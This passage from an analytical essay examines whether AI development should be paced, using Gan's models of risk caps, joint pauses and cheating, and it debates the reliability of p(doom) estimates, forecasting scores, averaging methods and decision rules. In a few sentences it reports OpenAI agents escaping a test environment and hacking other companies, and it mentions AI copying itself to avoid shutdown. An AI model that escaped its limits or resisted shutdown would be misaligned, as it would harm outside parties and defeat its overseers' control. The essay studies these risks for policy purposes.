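For equal states, the boundaries are at C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. Below 1.6, a state would race even if its rival had paused, and above 8.9 it would pause even if its rival were racing. A smaller prize for winning lowers both boundaries, to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser of a safe race still got 30% of the value of a win, perhaps through trade. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then has less effect on who wins. Two states in Trust could also move from racing to pausing without any change in these numbers, if diplomacy or inspections convinced each that the other would pause.

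A higher estimate of the risk makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a unilateral one harder to justify. If racing carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, the lower boundary falls to 0.6 and the upper one rises to 21. The upper boundary rises because states in the model gain speed by skipping safety work, so a state that takes more risk also moves faster. If the extra risk brought no extra speed, both boundaries would fall, to 0.3 and 3.1.

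Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, but they think governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls, a 2023 US executive order on AI safety, and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows concern about AI, but it is a poor guide to how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory. President Trump also revoked the executive order in January 2025.

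### A monthly cap and a deadline

A leading country may be able to slow down while staying ahead. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that limits how late any advance in AI may arrive. The deadline represents the threat from a rival. The AI Futures Project, whose example of a monthly cap Gan adapts, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies halted, so Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months. The group's full-speed scenario ends after 18 months with AI that outperforms top experts, which gives the companies up to 30 months to build it.

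Without new safety knowledge, the final system would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe within a month 94% likely. The cap is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% for each. Since the hazard is 57 times the cap, safety research must halve it about 5.8 times. If a company gives all its computing power to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The total is 17.2 months (calculated before rounding), which is within the 30 available.

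If safety research were half as productive, the same work would take more than 34 months, and a company could not keep both promises under any plan. Productivity would have to be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, of the assumed level. The real minimum is higher, because this figure assumes the company gives all its computing power to safety research, which would leave none for building the final system.

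Gan then describes a plan that does allow development. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the original full-speed schedule a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so at each stage it has four times as much as it would have had originally. It can therefore repeat that schedule with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and use the rest for safety research. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

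If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Full speed leaves a 75% chance at the assumed productivity, and a higher one if safety research is less productive. At the assumed productivity, the risk under the plan is only 2%. But customers receive no AI services for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. A regulator who was sure of the assumed productivity could choose a plan that starts with only 7.5 months of safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1% of that value, and the risk would be 8%.

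The 18 months, the 75% and the year's lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan infers this from the same group's estimate of about 40% risk under regulation, assuming that the regulation would work like a 12-month pause.

If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, the lowest possible productivity would fall to 0.50 and the plan would work at 0.59 or above, but customers would lose 43% of five years' services. Lowering the full-speed risk to 25%, 10% or 5% leaves the two figures at their original 0.57 and 0.69, but only because Gan tightens the cap in proportion. By the same arithmetic, a full-speed risk of 5% with the original cap would require only about one halving of the risk, or three months of safety research.

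The plan also depends on early safety lessons remaining useful for later systems. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, the plan fails even at the assumed productivity. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power throughout would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would stay in use longer at every stage. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power would grow during the pause and the company would then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The same pause starting in month 15 would raise the risk by 7.7 points, because the system in use during the pause would already be dangerous.

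### Joint pauses and cheating

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country to the model. The rival starts six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. It makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, and has less left to copy as it catches up. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under different policies.

| Policy | Full-speed development takes 18 months | Full-speed development takes 36 months |
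|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader's best unilateral pause | 29% | 49% |
| Joint pause of 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Joint pause of 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

In the 18-month scenario, the best unilateral pause lasts 12 months, because after that the follower would overtake the leader. A joint pause of the same length leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 29% with a unilateral pause. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer.

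All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country builds AI that outperforms top experts, for example because it uses that AI to protect itself from the other country's systems. If each country's development instead remains dangerous until that country finishes, the risk is 79% with a 24-month joint pause and 94% with the unilateral pause.

A monthly risk cap on the leader alone could make the world more dangerous. The cap reduces the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% when Gan leaves the follower out of the calculation, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when the follower is racing. It slows the leader most in the later stages, which gives the follower time to catch up and add its own risk when systems are most capable.

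An agreement to pause also has to survive the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly resumes development and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other country discovers the cheating in time and restarts the race. If p is the chance of timely discovery, cheating does not pay when:

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

This requires p to be at least 32%, so inspectors do not have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. But they must catch the follower before it overtakes the leader, and they have less time to do so as the pause goes on because computing power keeps growing. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the frozen leader, but one that waited two years would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would then need to detect cheating at about twice the rate, which at Gan's assumed cost would cost more than either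 country gains from the agreement.

In this example, the agreement is worth its cost only until month 18.9. The pauses that bring the risk down to 6.7% and 2.3% last longer than that. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement not worth its cost from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the limit would be month 25.5. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

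Very high and fairly low estimates of the risk can both weaken an agreement. The leader deters cheating by threatening to restart the race. If a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat is not credible, because the leader would do better to stay paused. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, so the agreement lasts only about three days at the same monitoring cost.

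### The case for pacing and the objections

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi endorses the request and stresses that its purpose is preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

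The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences.

Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". In Gan's summary, slower gains in capability could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei also thinks that safety researchers can now achieve far more than they could a few years ago, because current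 models help them. If he is right, a short delay could remove a lot of risk, but Gan points out that the argument contains no number that a regulator could rely on.

The essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). A company can admit evaluators and still keep up with its rivals, but it may fall behind if it slows down alone.

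The main geopolitical objection is that rivals will not slow down. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that soon after the October 2025 call for a prohibition, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause that outlasts the leader's advantage, which may be short. In Gan's model, a follower that relied entirely on its own research instead of copying would catch up in six months, not 12. The objection is weaker against a joint pause, but a joint pause requires inspections that work. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. The monitoring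 costs in the example do not include this security risk, so a real agreement could be harder to reach.

Other critics think that a pause would itself be dangerous. According to Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* (2026), they argue that defences against misuse need hands-on experience and that it makes no sense to regulate systems nobody has built. One case in Gan's first model bears on the point about experience. It assumes that, as systems improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of earlier safety knowledge becomes useless. The best time to start a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause and 75% for no pause. In this scenario, the need for experience justifies delaying a pause but not rejecting one.

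Progress could also be dangerously fast after a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very rapid advance once the agreement ends. Gan's results favouring early pauses assume that an advance of a given size is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, rapid catch-up after a pause could cancel some or all of its benefit.

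Some critics reject the estimates themselves. According to the same summary of opposing views, they argue that the case for a pause rests on a chain of assumptions that real AI systems have already disproved. Someone who believes this will expect a pause to remove almost no risk, so even a treaty that every country obeyed would not seem worth its drawbacks.

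## Whether the estimates are reliable enough for policy

Many people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe admit that they are guessing. Scribner notes that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is reporting a gut feeling. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but almost nobody would accept that level of danger from a plane or a drug.

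The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on such estimates. The version online in June 2026 had not been revised. They object partly on political grounds, saying that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a private investor, who may act on a hunch, a government that restricts something because of a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from. They do not object to forecasting for academic purposes or to help companies.

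### Counting, deducing and guessing

Forecasters usually justify a probability by counting similar past events, which they call a reference class. For AI catastrophe, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that AI catastrophe differs from other forecasting problems only in degree. When forecasters considered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had done so, but they could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements.

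Estimates of extinction risk may be unreliable even when data are plentiful. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, gives the example of terrorism, where researchers have found a regular pattern in the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks. Extending that pattern to human extinction gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause it in the next 50 years. But the pattern covers death tolls that differ by a factor of about a thousand, and extinction would be another ten million times larger. If the trend line curved slightly downwards, the true probability could be a thousand times smaller.

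Forecasters can sometimes deduce a probability from a trusted theory instead, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must perform as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and the estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

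The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for their answers, and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. A careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that their whole way of thinking is wrong, and no model can calculate that chance.

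This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as a measurement. Nobody has shown why the risk should be 3% and not 0.3%. But with so little known, nobody can show that the risk is negligible either.

### Whether a good record would help

A government might still trust a forecaster who has often been right. Forecasting sites score their users once the outcome of a question is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of one in a million and does not happen. A forecaster who said 1% overstated the probability by a factor of 10,000, but the penalty is only 0.0001 under the Brier score and about 0.01 under the logarithmic score.

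Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how long such an error could go undetected. Two forecasters answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never reports less than 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before the accurate forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring better.

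The second person never gives a forecast below ε, which is 0.01 here. Only a fraction ε of the events are unlikely enough for the two methods to differ. For those events, the average loss from exaggerating is proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gap is therefore proportional to ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck in which events happen creates much larger differences, with a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N) after N forecasts. The gap becomes visible only when N is around 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score. Including constant factors would raise these figures to about two billion and two trillion.

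So many questions are needed mainly because the forecasters answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would affect both equally. On the same assumptions, about 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of those would need to concern events less likely than 1%. Larger exaggerations could be detected with even fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

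Scoring could therefore expose people who generally exaggerate small risks. The greater obstacle is that AI catastrophe is not part of a series of similar events, so someone could have an excellent record on rare storms and bank failures and still be badly wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who predicts elections well and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

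For long-range questions, the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. In earlier tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works where evidence is scarce. People in a future tournament could score well by staying close to the published medians, and the resulting agreement would not mean anyone had learned more.

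### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

Narayanan and Kapoor think several biases push the estimates up. Many people go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful has reason to fear it. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, where concern about extinction is common. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate.

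titotal adds a mistake that can look like modesty. Asked about a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, a person who knows little about volcanoes might say 5%, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Percentages may encourage such answers, which would help to explain why members of the public gave far lower figures in the tournament's side experiment when they answered in odds. At least one of the two medians in that experiment must be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

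Other biases push the estimates down. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and some avoid information that would distress them. A forecaster can also underestimate a probability by splitting an event into many steps. In 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may underestimate the risk, but they leave those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others.

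The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored far higher than the tournament's participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters underestimated this progress the most. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and the superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across them. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the tournament's estimates should prefer those of the superforecasters.

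The same people did not necessarily underestimate the chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe requires not only powerful AI but also that the AI behaves dangerously and that people fail to stop it. Forecasters who were wrong about test scores could still be right about those other conditions. High scores may also be a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams.

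The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much an error about AI progress might affect risk estimates. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. For the period up to 2100, the median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If an expert accepts both figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 80%, their overall estimate should rise from 3.6% to 8.4%. That increase is large, but much smaller than the differences between the estimates of people who expect equally powerful AI.

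### What happened when opponents worked together

The Forecasting Research Institute studied those differences by bringing together 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the eight-week project, which ran in April and May 2023, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

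At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Lack of effort or understanding does not explain the remaining gap well, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. These three expected people to do more about the danger, which is different from accepting the sceptics' case.

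One of the best cruxes was whether an independent group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which at least resembles the evidence the sceptics wanted.

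Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Many sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while many concerned participants started from the history of life, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

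The disagreement about 2100 is therefore partly about timing, and someone who expects the danger in four centuries has less reason to support a pause in development now. But one sceptic with a low estimate wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show which group was right. Scholars who complete adversarial collaborations in other fields usually report a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026). The project does give reason to doubt that more discussion will soon produce a figure that everyone accepts.

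### How averaging changes the answer

Governments often see one figure that summarises many people's answers, and the method of averaging can change that figure a hundredfold. Suppose five forecasters put the risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 50%. The mean is 10.2%, while the median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability into odds, takes the fifth root of their product and converts the result back into a probability. The table shows how much each average changes when one person changes their answer.

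| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| Highest is 25% instead of 50% | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.13% |
| Lowest is one in a billion instead of one in 100,000 | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.025% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried forecaster. The geometric mean can drop sharply if one forecaster changes an estimate from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, although nobody can test the difference. The median avoids both problems, but it would stay at 0.1% even if the two most worried forecasters were certain of catastrophe.

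In an essay contest entry, a health economist argued that people overestimate the risk from AI because their intuition misleads them when they multiply several very uncertain probabilities. The economist surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk. The survey divided a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI into steps that must all happen, such as alignment proving hard and people failing to contain a misaligned system. Multiplying one typical answer for each step gave a risk of 18.7%. The economist then did the multiplication 5,000 times, using a randomly chosen respondent's answer for each step. The geometric mean of odds of the results was 1.6%. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. A single low answer makes the whole product small, and a high answer elsewhere cannot make up for it because no step can be more than 100% likely.

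Part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from mixing different people's answers. When a reader raised this objection, the economist also multiplied each respondent's own answers together.

| Method | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from different people mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing different people's estimates across steps assumes that someone who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. Suppose there are six steps, and one person gives 10% for each while another gives 99% for each. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because most combinations include several of the optimist's low figures. Most of those combinations match neither person's view, which is a problem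 if one of the two understands AI better.

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean makes an even bigger difference to the survey result. For a single person who is unsure how dangerous AI is, the mean is the right basis for weighing expected losses. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.002%, their overall probability of catastrophe is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.22%, which would understate the expected deaths by a factor of about 45. The mean therefore does not exaggerate the risk for this purpose, although Narayanan and Kapoor complain that scoring rules lead a forecaster with a wide range of possible values to report the mean when the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a true belief.

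When the answers come from different people, however, the mean gives every respondent equal credibility, including those with extreme views. Some evidence from other forecasting questions suggests that the geometric mean of odds combines opinions more accurately, but nobody can test this on extinction. The economist considers the spread of results more important than the 1.6% and wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

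### Whether governments can do without the numbers

Forecasters who defend the estimates often accept that the numbers are rough but argue that describing the risk in words is worse. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that "extremely unlikely" could mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%. People can misunderstand numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic, which suggests a threshold near 0.015%.

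In one reply to their essay, a Metaculus staff member uses the invasion of Ukraine to show that probabilities can be useful for events without a clear precedent. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion by the end of 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence for forecasting wars but weaker evidence for forecasting AI catastrophe, because wars have many precedents and this question had an answer within three months.

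Numbers also make a person's beliefs easier to check. The same reply gives the example of someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million. This person thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had only said that catastrophe was very unlikely and that an attack would worry them more.

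Other readers object that uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and say they would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident of either claim. Their argument about the burden of proof partly answers this objection, since a government could reject a restriction because its supporters had failed to justify it, without claiming to know that AI is safe. But the unreliability of the estimates does not settle who should bear that burden. Supporters of risk limits put it on developers, because developers expose other people to a danger without their consent.

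A government that refuses to use a probability may still act as if it had chosen one. In the earlier example, a pause that costs each American $40,000 and removes a fifth of the risk of extinction breaks even if that risk is 2%. A government that rejects the pause because the benefits seem too small for the cost is treating the risk as less than 2%, whether or not it publishes a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid that implication if the government instead rejects the pause because it cannot justify the restriction to the people affected.

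## Choosing a policy without a single probability

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% may have weighed a great deal of evidence or may be guessing. The figure doesn't show which, though a government might want to respond differently in each case. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

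### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star, meaning the weight of the evidence for it, is 1/6 because the person can be sure of only one star. The Plausibility of a star, meaning what the evidence against it leaves open, is 4/6 because two sides are certainly blank. If asked for a probability, the person might answer 1/3 because one of the three visible sides has a star. Belief and Plausibility differ because three sides are unseen. Once the person has seen all six, Belief, Plausibility and the probability are equal.

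Both terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the mathematician Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book. In ordinary probability, a juror who is 80% sure that a suspect is guilty must be 20% sure that he is innocent. Lohn describes a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses a man of murder. Her testimony supports an 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, the jury has learned nothing.

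An expert on AI could answer in the same way with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

p = C ÷ (C + N)

Two very different experts can then report the same probability.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe | Probability |
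|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert with no ignorance claims to know everything relevant and thinks the rest is chance, as with the roll of a familiar die. More research would not change that expert's answer. The expert with 99.6% ignorance has hardly any evidence, but three times as much of it points against catastrophe as toward it. A policymaker advised by this second expert has reason to pay for research and to prefer precautions that are easy to reverse, since the estimate could soon move a long way in either direction.

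Lohn applies the idea to the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. A triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. Both groups could therefore have found the evidence for catastrophe equally weak and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown, but nobody asked them the questions needed to check this.

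Under Lohn's formula for the probability, someone with very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], would have to call catastrophe certain. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) describes another conversion, which divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. It leaves the fully informed expert at 25% but puts the ignorant one at 49.9% (0.1% plus half of 99.6%). The two experts in the table report the same probability only because of the formula Lohn chose.

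Combining experts' answers is no easier than averaging their probabilities. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the standard method, Dempster's rule, gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, which is higher than either expert's figure. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the same rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either. Experts who have read the same papers do not have independent evidence, so Lohn suggests a different method for them, which gives a result between their individual answers. He acknowledges that the choice of method can produce strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to put numbers on something nobody can measure. He argues for using them because they show how much is unknown, but he does not say how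 a government should turn a triplet into a decision.

### Rules that need no probability

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when you cannot say how likely each possibility is. Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict AI development, and knows only that AI is either safe or dangerous. The losses below are invented and could be in any unit.

| | Cost if AI is safe | Cost if AI is dangerous | Worst cost | Largest regret |
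|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Do not restrict | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

The precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it is a general principle of international law. They say that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists do not agree on how large that risk is. On this view, the government in the table should restrict AI as soon as it has reason to take the danger seriously.

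The precautionary principle gives little help in choosing between restrictions, since a disclosure law and a permanent halt are both precautions. Opponents of a halt can also appeal to it, because the deaths that better medicine would have prevented are irreversible too. The principle also needs a test of which dangers to take seriously. Lohn's Plausibility cannot provide that test, because it is close to 100% for any claim people know almost nothing about, including an alien invasion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) instead bases plausibility on the quality of the evidence and on whether that evidence supports or contradicts the risk, since governments lack the resources to prepare for everything people can imagine.

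Under maximin, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 20 with the restriction and 100 without it, so the government should restrict. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an option's loss and the smallest loss available in the same circumstances. If AI is safe, restricting it has a regret of 5. If AI is dangerous, not restricting it has a regret of 80, because the loss is 100 instead of 20. Restricting therefore has the smaller maximum regret, so both rules recommend it.

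*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two rules agree only in special cases. They would disagree about a halt that leads to a loss of 60 if AI is safe and 90 if it is dangerous, perhaps because several countries would ignore the halt. Maximin favours the halt because its worst loss is 90, compared with 100 without it. Minimax regret rejects the halt because it would add a loss of 60 if AI is safe and prevent a loss of only 10 if AI is dangerous. Maximin ignores the losses a precaution causes when the danger does not exist, so it is a poor guide to expensive policies that might not work.

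Minimax regret also has problems. With two options and two possibilities, it always gives the same answer as minimising expected cost with a 50% chance for each possibility. Someone with good reason to believe there is a 1% chance that AI is dangerous would expect the restriction in the table to cost 5.15 and its absence to cost 1, but would still restrict under this rule. Denœux also shows that adding an option nobody chooses can reverse the result. If the government could also subsidise faster AI development, with a benefit of 90 if AI is safe and a cost of 200 if it is dangerous, the largest regret would be 95 for restricting, 90 for doing nothing and 180 for the subsidy. Doing nothing would then have the smallest maximum regret, so adding the subsidy would change the recommendation from restricting AI to leaving it alone.

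All these rules also require a list of what might happen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as the study of "known unknowns", and a government that divides the future into "safe" and "dangerous" may have left out the possibility that matters most. A longer list helps a little. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses minimax regret to choose how much computing power a developer should commit to safety research. It considers 13 sets of assumptions about matters such as how productive that research is and whether its lessons carry over to stronger models. For each set, it calculates how many percentage points more catastrophe risk a commitment would carry than the best commitment under those assumptions. The method doesn't require anyone to say which set is most likely, but it still needs a modelled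 estimate of the risk under each, so it avoids only some of the disputed probabilities.

### Which side of the threshold

In the table above, expected cost also favours the restriction if the danger is likely enough. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, restricting is cheaper when:

5 × (1 − p) + 20 × p < 100 × p

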